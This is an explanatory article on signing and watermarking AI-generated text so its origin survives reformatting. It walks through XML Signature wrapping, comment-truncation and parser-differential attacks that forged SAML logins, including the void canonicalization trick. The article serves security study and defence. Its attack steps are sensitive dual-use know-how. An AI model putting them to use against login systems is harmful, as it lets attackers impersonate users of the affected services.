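# Proving where AI-generated text came from after it has been reformatted, quoted or re-rendered

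## What a signature over text proves, and what ordinary handling does to text

The provenance of a text is the record of where it came from and what people have done to it since. For text from a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, the usual questions are which company's model produced it and whether the words have changed since. Plain text alone can't settle either question, since anyone can type a sentence and attribute it to a chatbot. A screenshot of the conversation adds little evidence. To show this, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab in 2023 edited a ChatGPT exchange in the browser so that the model appeared to give an answer it never gave, then took a screenshot.

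A company that runs a model (its provider) can supply better evidence in two ways. It can attach a digital signature, which is a value that the provider makes with a secret key and other people can check, or it can bias the model's choice of words slightly so that a statistical test can detect the bias later. Signatures are older and much better understood, but text is awkward to sign because people rarely leave it unchanged. They paste it into other programs, quote half of it or fix a typo, mostly without meaning any harm. A proof of origin is of little use if these changes break it, but it is worse if no change can break it, because it would then also attribute words to the provider that the provider never issued.

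### Hashing, signing and verifying

NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, builds signatures from a hash function and a pair of keys. A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length. The standard requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs that share a digest. Changing one bit of the input changes the digest completely, so the digests of two nearly identical texts look no more alike than those of two unrelated ones. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing a model's answer then goes like this:

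1. The provider computes the hash of the exact bytes of the answer.
2. It runs a signing algorithm on the hash and its private key. The result is the signature, which it sends out inside the document or separately (a detached signature).
3. The recipient computes the hash of the bytes that arrived.
4. The recipient runs a verification algorithm on that hash, the signature and the provider's public key. The outcome is valid or invalid, with nothing in between.

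The recipient also needs to know who owns the public key. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and, in NIST's example, claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted third party that ties a public key to a named owner.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If all of that is in order, the recipient knows that the provider's private key signed exactly these bytes. This evidence is narrow, but it is strong enough to show to a third party if the signer later denies having signed.

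A valid signature does not show that the signed text is true, since a provider can sign a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that it also does not establish that a document's recorded history is true or complete. His own paper shows how complicated that history can be. He posed the question, GPT-5.6 Pro suggested structures and wrote portions of the early drafts, he rewrote most sections, and then GPT-5.6 Pro and a second model, Claude Fable 5.1, criticized the result. A signature from OpenAI over one of those drafts would have been valid, but a reader could have learned little from it about who wrote the published paper.

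A person's signature has the same limits. *ClawXiv* (2026), a proposal for an archive of research done jointly by people and AI, considers a case where an AI writes a substantive draft and a person makes only minor corrections. It argues that treating the person's signature as a claim of authorship would be false, and that the signature should be read as approval, meaning that the person reviewed the text and released it.

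A signature also covers only the data that went into it. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested this on images. A signature over only the image's hash stayed valid in all 100 trials in which the experimenters swapped the accompanying context, while a signature that also covered the context failed in all 100. The same applies to chatbots. If a provider signs the answer "Yes, in most cases" without the prompt, the signature still verifies if someone puts a different question above it.

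### Bytes, characters and what the reader sees

Most of the trouble arises because a signature covers exact bytes, while people compare texts by how they look. A computer stores text as bytes, which programmers write as pairs of hexadecimal digits. An encoding, usually UTF-8, maps the bytes to characters from the Unicode standard, and a screen or printer turns the characters into shapes. Two texts can therefore look the same but have different bytes.

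| What the reader sees | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| ' | straight apostrophe | 27 |
| ’ | curly apostrophe | E2 80 99 |
| é | one character, e with acute accent | C3 A9 |
| é | the letter e, then a combining accent | 65 CC 81 |

The two apostrophes look nearly alike, and the two accented letters should look identical. But the bytes differ in both pairs, so the hashes differ too, and a single such swap invalidates the signature over the whole document, however long it is.

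The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls the one-character é and its two-character spelling canonically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. Unicode normalization rewrites such spellings into one form. Form NFC generally uses the combined character and form NFD the separated one, and after either, equivalent strings have identical bytes. Two further forms, NFKC and NFKD, also merge characters that are only loosely the same, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5. None of the four merges the straight apostrophe with the curly one, which Unicode counts as separate characters. A checker that normalizes text before hashing it will therefore produce the same hash for either spelling of é, but a different hash if a straight apostrophe has become curly.

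Apostrophes often change. Word and PowerPoint can turn straight quotation marks into curly ones as the user types, according to Microsoft's *Smart quotes in Word and PowerPoint*, so someone who retypes a quoted sentence may alter it without noticing. Models also use apostrophes inconsistently. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that searches for contractions such as "don't" in texts from a dozen models missed some, because the texts used eight different Unicode characters as apostrophes.

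Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, measured how characters change when nobody means to change them. He compared the published abstracts of 4,000 randomly chosen biomedical research articles with the copies that four bibliographic services return. When the original had a curly apostrophe, the copy also had one in 97.7% of cases for Crossref, 95.5% for Semantic Scholar, 24.5% for OpenAlex and 0.2% for PubMed. PubMed replaces curly quotes and long dashes with plain keyboard characters. OpenAlex kept none of the special spaces, such as the no-break space, because it stores each abstract as an index of words and their positions, without the characters between them. More than half of the abstracts contained curly quotes or dashes. If the publishers had signed the original bytes, PubMed's substitutions alone would have made the signature fail on more than half of its copies,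 and hardly any reader could have seen the difference.

### The ordinary changes

Character substitution is the mildest change text goes through between the model and the reader. The changes below come up again with every method of proving origin.

| Change | Typical case | Effect for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| New line breaks and spaces | An email program rewraps long lines | None, or a different layout |
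| Unicode normalization | A program rewrites e plus accent as é | None |
| Markdown turned into HTML | Asterisks around a word become italics | Same words, new formatting |
| Excerpting | Someone quotes two sentences out of ten | Fewer words, all of them original |
| Splicing | Someone sets the text among paragraphs of their own | Original words mixed with others |
| Light editing | Someone corrects a spelling or cuts an adverb | Nearly the same words |
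| Paraphrase or translation | Someone restates the text or puts it into French | Similar content, other words |
| Screenshot | Someone posts a picture of the text | Same words, but no text bytes |

Chatbots commonly write in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses asterisks, hashes and hyphens for emphasis, headings and lists. A chat window converts the Markdown to HTML, the language of web pages, for display. A user who copies from the window gets the rendered text and usually loses the asterisks that the model produced. The original Markdown cannot be reliably recovered from that text. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024), which sets out the standard version of Markdown, defines a document as characters rather than bytes and allows a line to end in any of three ways. A converter need not preserve whether the source contained the sign © or its HTML spelling. Converters also interpret Markdown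 differently, so the same file can appear as a list on one site and as a paragraph on another.

Even plain copying can remove invisible characters from text, depending on the program. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested this by planting 130 invisible characters in a text and counting how many survived. Pages on Wikipedia and Reddit kept all 130. Copying from a PDF preserved 20 in Evince, 19 in Chrome, 6 in Acrobat and none in Firefox.

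Any piece cut from a normalized string is still normalized, but two normalized strings joined together may not be, because an accent at the start of the second can attach to the last letter of the first. The larger problem is that a hash covers the whole text, so it can't be used to check an excerpt. This limit affects the Harvard Library Innovation Lab's suggestion that providers pool the hashes of everything their models generate, so that the public could look up a suspect passage. The scheme would work only as far as approximate matching could link slightly altered text to the original.

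### Two ways to fail

A check of origin can wrongly reject text that people handled honestly, or accept text that the signer never issued. Forgery is deliberately causing a wrongful acceptance.

If its key is kept safe, an ordinary signature almost never accepts text it should not, but it can also reject content that did come from the signer. In the *PP-Mark* tests, signatures over image hashes verified for all 100 originals, but for none after heavy JPEG compression or after cropping and resizing. A signature over text can fail even when nobody changes the text. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Bileve, a scheme that signs token IDs, the numbers that stand for the word fragments a model works with. The recipient gets the text without the token IDs and has to split it into tokens again, and the splits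 do not always fall in the same places. Verification failed on 91.1% of unmodified texts, but succeeded on all of them when it was run on the stored token IDs.

The remedy for false rejection is tolerance, and its price is easiest to see in a definition that Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, give for an ideal check. Write $\zeta$ for the text under examination and $\Phi(\zeta, y) = 1$ for "$\zeta$ is close enough to $y$". The check should satisfy

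$$\text{accept } \zeta \iff \text{the provider issued some } y \text{ with } \Phi(\zeta, y) = 1.$$

The check is robust if every close text passes, which rules out wrongful rejection, and unforgeable if only close texts pass. Both properties depend on $\Phi$, the rule for what counts as close. For an ordinary signature, "close" means identical. A looser rule accepts more honest copies, but it also accepts every other text that is just as close. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff. A strict signature-style definition would count any modified text that still verifies as a forgery, so they count only those far from everything the provider issued. Under their definition, someone can reverse a text's meaning by deleting the word "not" without the result counting as a forgery. Lin and colleagues also doubt that any single rule of closeness can match people's judgments about attribution.

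Tolerating changes to a signed text does harm when the accepted versions include ones the signer would disown. A rule that ignores only the difference between two kinds of line ending gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit in ordinary prose.

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that a secret key sets and a statistical test detects. The pattern is spread over the whole text, so it can survive a good deal of editing, but the test gives a degree of evidence rather than a plain yes or no. Feng and colleagues altered texts carrying four existing watermarks, either by replacing 5 to 10% of the tokens at random or by having another model flip the sentiment. They then tested whether each watermark's own score could distinguish the altered texts from the intact ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, the scores caught at most 23.1% of the altered texts in any setting, and none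 in several settings, so a watermark would mostly survive even an edit that reversed what the model wrote.

Canonicalization is the classic form of tolerance, and a much stricter one. The signer and recipient agree on a rule $C$ that rewrites data into one standard form. The signer hashes $C(m)$ instead of the message $m$, the recipient hashes $C(m')$ for the received message $m'$, and the signature is valid exactly when $C(m') = C(m)$. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for signing the responses of language-model services, does this for JSON, a common data format. Two JSON objects can hold the same data but differ in spacing, field order or whether 1 is written as 1.0, and canonicalization gives them the same bytes. The check uses no threshold or probability. The signature is as hard to forge as before, except that it now covers every message with the same canonical form.

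Whether that exception matters depends on the rule. NFC is about as safe as a text rule can be. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, so a signature over the NFKC form of one is equally valid for the other. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because it may remove distinctions that carry meaning. The rule Feng and colleagues use in their watermark goes further. It strips invisible characters, applies NFKC, replaces look-alike letters, ignores capitals and collapses spaces. This is mostly harmless for a news story, but ignoring capitals merges cobalt (Co) with carbon monoxide (CO), and collapsing spaces can change what a Python program does, because Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to structure the code.

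With any canonical form of this kind, the signature still fails if the text is excerpted, translated or corrected for spelling, because the words themselves change. Canonicalization also tends to mean that one program puts the document into canonical form and verifies the signature, while another reads the document and acts on it. The two programs may disagree about which part of the document the signature covers, as has happened with signed XML documents.

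## XML Signature and the attacks that moved signed content

XML is a text format that stores data in nested elements, each marked by an opening and a closing tag. It resembles HTML, but each application can define its own tags. Around 2000, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force developed XML Signature, a standard for signing XML documents. It allows a signature to remain valid after several kinds of legitimate changes to the document. From 2005 on, researchers showed that attackers could exploit this tolerance to pass off unsigned content as signed.

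### Why the standard signs parts of documents

Older signature formats such as OpenPGP compute one hash over the whole document. The XML working group needed signatures that could cover part of a document as well as all of it, and that would still verify after people added or deleted other parts (Reagle, 2000, *XML Signature Requirements*). For example, if one office signs the fixed text of a form, another fills in the fields and a third adds its own signature, the first signature should still verify.

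The group also couldn't count on the bytes staying the same. Most programs read an XML file into a tree, then write the tree back out as text. *XML Signature Syntax and Processing Version 1.1* (Bartel, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) lists what this loses, including attribute order, extra spaces inside tags and the original line endings. The tags `<price id="p1" currency="USD">` and `<price currency="USD"  id="p1">` mean the same thing to any XML program, but they have different hashes.

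The standard therefore relies on canonicalization, which converts the XML into a form called Canonical XML. This evens out differences in the markup without changing the words. It doesn't apply Unicode normalization, so a program that rewrites a two-character é as one character still breaks the signature.

### How an XML signature is built

The signature is itself an XML element, with this structure:

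```
Signature
  SignedInfo
    CanonicalizationMethod    how to canonicalize SignedInfo
    SignatureMethod           which signing algorithm to use
    Reference, URI "#a1"      which element the signature covers
      Transforms              how to prepare that element for hashing
      DigestMethod            which hash function to use
      DigestValue             the resulting hash
  SignatureValue              the signature over SignedInfo
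  KeyInfo                     optional: the key to check it with
```

To sign an element, a program finds it by its ID attribute (here "a1"), applies the transforms, hashes the result and stores the hash in DigestValue. It can do this for several elements, with one Reference for each. Then it canonicalizes SignedInfo and signs that. If reference $i$ points to the element with ID $u_i$ and lists the transforms $T_i$, then

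$$d_i = H\big(T_i(\text{element with ID } u_i)\big), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}\big(C(\text{SignedInfo})\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $C$ is canonicalization and SignedInfo contains every $u_i$, $T_i$ and $d_i$. The private key thus signs a list of IDs, instructions and hashes, and the hashes tie the list to the content. The recipient recomputes each $d_i$, compares it with the stored value and checks $\sigma$ with the public key. If any of these steps fails, the signature is invalid.

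Much of the flexibility comes from transforms, which change the content before it is hashed. One removes the Signature element, which is necessary when a signature sits inside the element it covers, because it can't cover its own value. Another uses XPath, a language for selecting parts of an XML document, to leave out fields that people may still fill in. A third runs a program in XSLT, a language for rewriting XML. Bartel and colleagues warn that a signature doesn't secure anything a transform discards.

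The standard also allows a signed element to be moved. An XML element inherits some settings from the elements around it, mainly namespaces, which identify the vocabulary a tag belongs to. Ordinary Canonical XML includes these settings in the form that gets hashed, so putting a signed element inside a new envelope can break the signature. A variant called Exclusive XML Canonicalization leaves out the inherited settings that the element doesn't use. The signature then survives the move, but it gives almost no evidence of where in the document the element belongs.

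### Single sign-on with SAML

One of the most important users of XML Signature is the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), which many companies, universities and governments use for single sign-on. The user logs in once, at an identity provider such as the employer's login server. When the user then opens another service, the identity provider issues a signed statement about who the user is, called an assertion, and the user's browser delivers it to the service. In outline, the browser delivers this:

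```
Response
  Assertion, ID "123"
    Issuer: the employer's login server
    Signature, refers to "#123"
    Subject: alice
    Conditions: valid until 09:05, only for the payroll service
    Statement: alice logged in at 09:00
```

The SAML standard requires the signature to cover the assertion or an element that encloses it, and to refer to the signed element by ID. The service lets in whoever the Subject names, so the login depends on the signature. Encrypting the connection keeps outsiders from reading the document, but the user can still read it and alter it before sending it on.

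### Signature wrapping

A service that receives this document has two jobs. It must check the signature, and it must find out who is logging in. In many systems two separate pieces of software do these jobs, and each searches the document in its own way. With an honest document, both find the same assertion:

```
Response
  Assertion 123: "the user is alice"        verified, and read
    Signature, refers to 123
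```

In a signature wrapping attack, the attacker moves the signed assertion to a place where the application won't look and puts a new one where it will:

```
Response
  Assertion 999: "the user is the admin"    read, never verified
  Some element the application ignores
    Assertion 123: "the user is alice"      verified, never read
      Signature, refers to 123
```

The signature checker follows the reference to ID 123, finds alice's assertion with every character intact and returns "valid". The application then takes the first assertion in the response and logs the attacker in as the administrator. The attacker doesn't need to break the hash or the signing algorithm, or to have the private key.

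The flaw is in the result that the verifier passes to the application. A bare true or false shows whether something in the document is validly signed, but not whether the signature covers the content the application is about to use.

The standard warned about this. Bartel and colleagues advise anyone who trusts a document because of its signature to work on the data that was actually signed, after all transforms, and not on the original document. The heading of that advice, "See" What is Signed, already appeared in the March 2001 version, Eastlake's *XML-Signature Syntax and Processing* (2001). But the advice is for application developers, and a verification library can fully follow the standard and still return only true or false.

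### The first accounts

McIntosh and Austel (2005), in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures*, gave the first detailed account of attacks that move signed XML elements. They noticed the problem when another standards group asked them how best to sign one element of a SOAP message. SOAP is an XML format for requests between programs, with an envelope that holds a header and a body. McIntosh and Austel point out that an element's meaning depends on its name, attributes, content and position in the document. A signature that refers to the element by ID protects all of these except its position.

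Their example is a service that sells stock quotes. A customer signs the body of a request for IBM's share price. An attacker moves this body into an invented header element, which SOAP software ignores by default, and adds a new body requesting another stock's price. The signature still verifies, so the service may answer the attacker's request and charge the customer for it.

The service can stop this attack by requiring a signature on the body directly under the envelope, not just on some element named Body. But this rule works only for elements that every message must contain. Suppose the customer also signs an optional reply address, and the service answers over the incoming connection when a message has none. An attacker can move the signed address into a part of the message that the software ignores. The service then finds no reply address and answers the attacker, even if it requires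 a signature on any reply address present. The damage comes only from hiding signed context, much like showing a chatbot's signed answer without its prompt.

McIntosh and Austel proposed that the sender refer to such an element by its full path from the top of the document. If someone moves the element, the path no longer leads to it and verification fails. This did not fully protect a signed timestamp, because SOAP security allows two headers with the same name, and an attacker can move the timestamp from one to the other. They found a fix for that header but not for the general case, and they had no general defense against reordering elements that the sender had signed separately.

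Two years later, the security consultant Brad Hill sorted the known attacks on signed XML into seven classes in *A Taxonomy of Attacks against XML Digital Signatures & Encryption* (2007). Several of them only slow down or crash the recipient's server. In his example of wrapping, the attacker only rearranges signed content. An order lists one box of pencils at $1.50 and 100 laptops at $2,500 each, and the signature covers the two price elements separately. If someone swaps the prices, the signature stays valid because neither element has changed, but the total drops from $250,001.50 to $2,650. A model's answer would have the same weakness if its provider signed every paragraph separately, because anyone could rearrange the paragraphs and each one would still verify.

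Two other classes in the survey involve a similar mismatch. A signature may refer to content on another server, which can send one version to the signature checker and then a different one to the application. Many libraries also check a signature against whatever key comes with it, without confirming whose key it is. A developer used to web encryption, where the software checks certificates automatically, may not realize that this step is missing.

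Hill also criticized the many programs that followed the references and ran the transforms before verifying the signature over SignedInfo, because they carried out instructions before knowing who had written them. XSLT made this especially dangerous, because some XSLT software can start other programs on the server. Hill advised checking the key and SignedInfo before anything else, and W3C later gave the same advice in its best practices. This protects the server but does not prevent wrapping, where SignedInfo is genuine. Hill recommended signing the whole document wherever possible to guard against wrapping.

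### Amazon's cloud and the SAML survey

Amazon let customers control their rented servers on EC2 through signed SOAP messages. In *Vulnerable Cloud*, Gruschka and Lo Iacono (2009) reported a wrapping flaw in EC2 that Amazon had fixed after they disclosed it. In *All Your Clouds are Belong to us*, Somorovsky, Heiderich and colleagues (2011) defeated the control interfaces of EC2 and Amazon's storage service, S3, with new variants of wrapping and with cross-site scripting, a web attack unrelated to signatures. Classical wrapping was enough against Eucalyptus, an open-source program for running a private cloud.

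The Register (2011) traced the weakness to Amazon's interface verifying signatures in one step and interpreting the XML in another. An attacker could have used this to stop a customer's virtual machines or delete their images. In its bulletin *Reported SOAP Request Parsing Vulnerabilities* (2011), AWS acknowledged that the service might have processed requests with duplicate elements or missing signatures. It said it had corrected the errors and that no customers had been affected.

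The largest study of these attacks is *On Breaking SAML* (2012), by Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues. Over 18 months they tested 14 SAML systems, including Salesforce, an IBM security appliance and the software behind Danish government websites. They assumed an attacker who was weak by cryptographic standards, with only one signed assertion and no ability to intercept encrypted traffic. The attacker could get the assertion by registering as an ordinary user or by finding one in a support forum, even if it had expired.

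To test the systems methodically, the researchers worked out how an attacker could arrange the forged assertion, the original assertion and the signature in a document. The three can all sit on one level or be nested across two or three levels, which gives 24 arrangements. Some of these invalidate the signature and others violate the SAML standard, but not every service checked for such violations.

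Eleven of the 14 systems accepted a forged assertion through wrapping. Fairly simple rearrangements worked on ten of them, and a more elaborate one worked on the eleventh, a widely used library called OpenSAML. Three systems, including two of the eleven, accepted assertions with no valid signature, because they either skipped the check when the signature was missing or never made it. Only Microsoft SharePoint 2010 and SimpleSAMLphp resisted every test. An attack either always worked on a given system or never did, and a successful attacker could log in as any user of the identity provider.

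The details are more troubling than the count, because several of the broken systems already had sensible defenses:

- Three systems used signatures over the entire response, as Hill had recommended, and all three failed. The signature referred to the response by its ID, so an attacker could place the complete signed response inside a new one.
- OpenSAML checked that the signed assertion and the one it was about to use had the same ID, and it rejected documents in which two elements shared an ID. But a bug in another library left some parts of the document out of the search for duplicates. The two assertions could then share an ID, and the signature checker and the application each picked a different one.
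- Salesforce responded to the first report by accepting only messages with a single assertion. Somorovsky and colleagues tested the fix by hand and found nothing. A few months later their automated tool got through by hiding the original assertion in a field meant for the name of the intended recipient. Salesforce then changed its defenses again, without saying how, and this time they stopped every attack the team had.
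- The OneLogin toolkits didn't check what kind of content the signature covered. Anything the identity provider had ever signed would do, including the public file that describes its service.

The OneLogin case is also relevant to AI-generated text, because a company that runs a language model would sign an enormous number of texts, many of them at the request of strangers. If a checker verifies only that the company signed something in the document, an attacker can get a suitable signature by using the chatbot.

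Somorovsky and colleagues reported all the flaws to the vendors and helped fix many of them. *Verification of SAML Tokens* (2014), a follow-up study, found that wrapping attacks still worked elsewhere, on 11 of the 22 implementations tested.

### Using only what was verified

All of these failures happen because the signature checker reports only whether the signature is valid, and the application then searches the document separately. *On Breaking SAML* proposes two ways to give the application more information.

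In the simpler defense, the checker passes on only the content that went into a verified hash. A forged assertion can't reach the application unless the attacker can forge the signature, so the application can search the document by any method. Many applications also need the surrounding structure, so Somorovsky and colleagues suggest keeping the elements that enclose signed content and deleting all other unsigned elements and all unsigned text. If the unsigned text stayed, an attacker could write false claims into the enclosing elements.

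The other proposal leaves the document whole and labels the verified parts. The checker picks a random value of $\ell$ bits, attaches it to every verified element and passes it to the application separately. The application uses an element only if it carries the right value. An attacker has to forge a signature or guess the value, so the chance of success is at most

$$\max\big(p_{\text{forge}},\, 2^{-\ell}\big),$$

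where $p_{\text{forge}}$ is the chance of forging the signature. For 128 bits the second term is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.

SimpleSAMLphp already used a version of the filter. It copies each assertion out of the response into a separate tree, checks that the signature inside refers to exactly that tree, verifies the signature there and reads the user's name from the same tree. This was comparatively easy because one program verifies the signature and reads the name, using the same libraries. The method doesn't work with every identity provider because it puts special requirements on the responses.

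The rule is harder to follow when a company buys a security gateway that checks signatures and forwards valid documents to another vendor's application, because the application's developers can't know which element the gateway checked. Filtering also fails if the signature uses XSLT or certain XPath transforms, because the hashed data may no longer resemble the document the application expects. In 2012 no XML signature library offered the filter. The SAML format doesn't allow extra attributes on an assertion, so a label would have to go into a kind of XML note that the format does permit.

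Alternatives that still gave only a yes-or-no answer did worse. Somorovsky and colleagues describe a proposal to record the elements surrounding the signed one in the message, but other researchers showed that it was ineffective. McIntosh and Austel proposed referring to signed elements by path, which attackers could defeat in some cases by manipulating namespaces. Strict format checks could stop wrapping, but they required a special format description for each application, left no room for extensions, and made processing much slower.

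The rule applies to canonicalization as well. Bartel and colleagues consider a signature checker that ignores capitalization while the application reads the original text. An attacker can then change a letter's case without breaking the signature, and the application may act differently. They recommend against such normalization, but say that an application that uses it should always work on the normalized form. For prose, software that verifies the NFKC form of a text would also have to display that form. An attacker would then gain nothing by swapping 10⁵ and 105, but every honest copy of 10⁵ would be wrongly displayed as 105.

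W3C (2009) tried to simplify the standard in a working draft. It conceded that the system of references and transforms was "very general and open-ended" and invited misuse, and it proposed a new syntax with a separate element for selecting what to sign. W3C later stopped developing the draft as a standard and published *XML Signature Syntax and Processing Version 2.0* (2015) only as an informative note.

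Developers have mostly had to rely on guidance instead. Navya and Sasidhar's IBM guide, *What is XML Signature wrapping?*, rightly starts by telling developers to make sure the element they use is the one that carries the signature. It also recommends unique IDs, format checks and a limit of one assertion per message. *On Breaking SAML* describes successful attacks on OpenSAML, which relied on unique IDs and format checks, and on Salesforce, which relied on the one-assertion limit. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* demonstrates that wrapping still works against some recent SAML libraries.

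## Canonicalization and parser faults in single sign-on software since 2018

A wrapping attack leaves the signed assertion intact but hides it. Since 2018, researchers have also found ways to alter the assertion, or forge a new one, without invalidating the signature. These attacks exploit faults in the software that converts XML to canonical form, or in the parsers, which turn a document's text into a tree of elements.

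### What Canonical XML ignores

Boyer's *Canonical XML Version 1.0* (2001) defines how to convert an XML document to canonical form. Apart from a few unusual cases, two documents with the same canonical form are supposed to be equivalent for the application that reads them. The conversion sorts attributes, standardizes the spaces inside tags, puts attribute values in double quotes, removes redundant namespace declarations and expands any abbreviations the document defines. It keeps every space in the text between tags.

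| Difference between two copies | Same canonical form? |
|---|---|
| Attributes in another order | Yes |
| Extra spaces inside a tag | Yes |
| `<note/>` instead of `<note></note>` | Yes |
| A comment added | Yes, in the usual version |
| An extra space between two words | No |
| A processing instruction added | No |
| Another prefix for the same namespace | No |
| The color `black` instead of `rgb(0,0,0)` | No |

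Comments are notes for people who read the XML source, and most programs skip them. Processing instructions are notes for programs, such as which style sheet to use. Boyer's rules keep processing instructions but have two versions for handling comments. All software must support the version that drops comments, while support for the version that keeps them is only recommended. SAML systems usually drop comments.

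A signer who chooses to keep comments may still fail to sign them. When a signature refers to an element by its ID, as SAML requires, XML Signature deletes the comments before canonicalization starts. Bartel and colleagues give a longer form of reference that preserves them, but software doesn't have to support it. When a user of XMLSec, an XML signature library, asked in 2008 whether the missing comments were a bug, the library's author replied that this was one of the "dark corners" of the standard (Sanin, 2008, *Including comments in signatures*).

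### Comments that shortened user names

In December 2017 an internal audit at Duo Security, a company that makes login software, found that a comment could change who was logging in. Ludwig (2018), in *Identity Theft*, explains how. Suppose an attacker has an ordinary account called alice2 and wants to get into alice's. The attacker logs in, receives a signed assertion for alice2 and inserts a comment into the name before passing the assertion on:

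```
Name as signed                    alice2
Name as delivered                 alice (comment) 2
Text the signature checker hashes alice2
Name the application reads        alice
```

The signature checker drops the comment, so the hash matches. But the application reads the original document, where the comment splits the name into two pieces of text. Several XML libraries return only the first piece as the element's text, so an application that uses one logs the attacker in as alice.

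The attacker can only cut off the end of a name, so the danger depends on how a service names its users. Ludwig saw little opportunity with random identifiers but plenty with numbered ones, since user_104 can become user_10. Cutting off the end of a group name could also turn membership of "Administrators (HR)" into membership of "Administrators". Some identity providers let employees edit the profile field that becomes their user name, so an attacker could pick a name that shortens to the victim's. A second login step at the identity provider, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker completes it for their own account.

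It is hard to say which program was wrong. The canonicalization followed the rules, and Ludwig calls the behavior of the XML libraries arguably correct, though not intuitive. The documentation for one of them, REXML, includes an example of it. In the March 2002 edition of XML Signature, Eastlake and his co-editors noted that comments removed for signing still exist in the parsed document and can separate pieces of text, but they presented this as a tip for people writing filters, not as a security warning.

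CERT/CC's *Multiple SAML libraries may allow authentication bypass via incorrect XML canonicalization* (2018) lists several of the fixed releases, and Ludwig gives others:

| Software | Fixed in version |
|---|---|
| ruby-saml | 1.7.0 |
| python-saml | 2.4.0 |
| python3-saml | 1.4.0 |
| SAMLBase | 1.2.7 |
| Shibboleth | 2.6.1 |
| GitLab | 10.7.0 |
| Duo Network Gateway | 1.2.10 |
| Pulse Secure products | 8.3R6 and 9.0R2 |

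Clever also patched its saml2-js library. Two Symantec products were still vulnerable when Ludwig gave his talk.

Ludwig advised developers to reject any SAML document that contains comments or isn't already in canonical form. The developers of Shibboleth, a single sign-on system, considered having the parser ignore comments, which their Java library already did by default. According to their ticket, *Additional nodes can be added to XML without breaking signature*, backup copies of configuration files would then lose their comments, and files signed with comments included would no longer verify.

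The Python library pyXMLSecurity already had a safer design. After the earlier wrapping attacks, its developers had decided that the library should return only the processed content once it had checked a signature, according to a message on a mailing list of SUNET, the Swedish university network. An application that reads this content gets the name the provider signed, with the comment already removed.

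### Two parsers in ruby-saml

In 2024 GitHub was considering ruby-saml, an open-source library, for its own logins. A researcher known as ahacker1 had just found a way to bypass the library's signature check, so GitHub invited outside researchers to look for more. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes a flaw that ahacker1 and a GitHub employee then found independently. Ruby-saml used two parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, while verifying a single signature, and they could parse the same document differently, which is called a parser differential.

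The two checks on an XML signature, of SignedInfo against the public key and of the assertion against its listed hash, are only useful if both use the same SignedInfo. But ruby-saml took SignedInfo from Nokogiri for the first check and the listed hash from REXML for the second. If $S_N$ is the SignedInfo that Nokogiri finds and $S_R$ the one that REXML finds, the library accepted an assertion $A$ whenever

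$$\text{Verify}\big(\sigma, C(S_N)\big) = \text{valid} \quad \text{and} \quad H\big(C(A)\big) = d(S_R),$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature value, $C$ is canonicalization, $H$ is the hash function and $d(S)$ is the hash listed in $S$. With an honest document, $S_N$ and $S_R$ are the same. An attacker could build a document in which $S_N$ was genuine and $S_R$ was invented, with a hash that matched a forged assertion. Both checks then passed, although nobody had signed the hash of the forged assertion. The application read that assertion and logged the attacker in as any user they liked.

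To do this, the attacker needed one valid signature from the organization's identity provider. They could get one from their own login or, in some cases, from a signed file that the provider had published about its service. GitHub confirmed that an attacker could exploit the flaw in GitLab.

Fixing it took four months from the first report on November 4, 2024. Eight days after that report, the GitHub employee found a different disagreement between the parsers that bypassed the planned fix. Removing one of the parsers would have broken other software that relied on the library, so the final fix kept both. OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025) lists the repaired versions as 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 for ruby-saml, and 1.10.6, 2.1.3 and 2.2.3 for omniauth-saml, which builds on it. The companion flaw is CVE-2025-25292.

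GitHub points out that the library could have used two parsers safely if it had read the listed hash from the SignedInfo it had already extracted to check with the public key. It would then not have used $S_R$, and the parsers' disagreement would have been harmless.

### An empty string with a valid hash

The patch in ruby-saml 1.12.4 stopped the known attacks by rejecting badly formed XML and any document with a document type declaration. This declaration is an optional block at the top of an XML file that can define abbreviations and default values. In *The Fragile Lock*, PortSwigger, a company that makes security-testing software, used this version to argue that such patches aren't enough because the two parsers could still disagree in other ways.

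Several of the disagreements involved namespaces. An element can have two attributes with the same short name, such as ID, if they belong to different namespaces. Some lookup functions ignore the namespace and return only one of the two, and REXML and Nokogiri could return different ones. REXML also treated certain reserved names as ordinary attributes, so an attacker could hide a signature from one parser but not the other. The strict format checks in ruby-saml didn't prevent this, because SAML provides extension fields that can hold almost anything.

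The software should remove the signature from the assertion before hashing, but in PortSwigger's document it left a fake one in place. This was the one remaining obstacle, because the attacker would have needed an assertion that contained its own hash, which is not feasible to construct.

PortSwigger got around this by making canonicalization fail. A namespace's name is normally a full web address. Boyer's rules require software to report a failure if the name is a relative address, and Boyer and Marcy's *Canonical XML 1.1* (2007) keeps this requirement. The XML library underneath Nokogiri raised an error, but Nokogiri returned an empty string instead of stopping, and ruby-saml hashed that string. The hash of an empty string is always the same, so the attacker could compute it and write it into the document in advance. The checker therefore verified zero bytes, while the application read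 a complete forged assertion. PortSwigger calls this void canonicalization.

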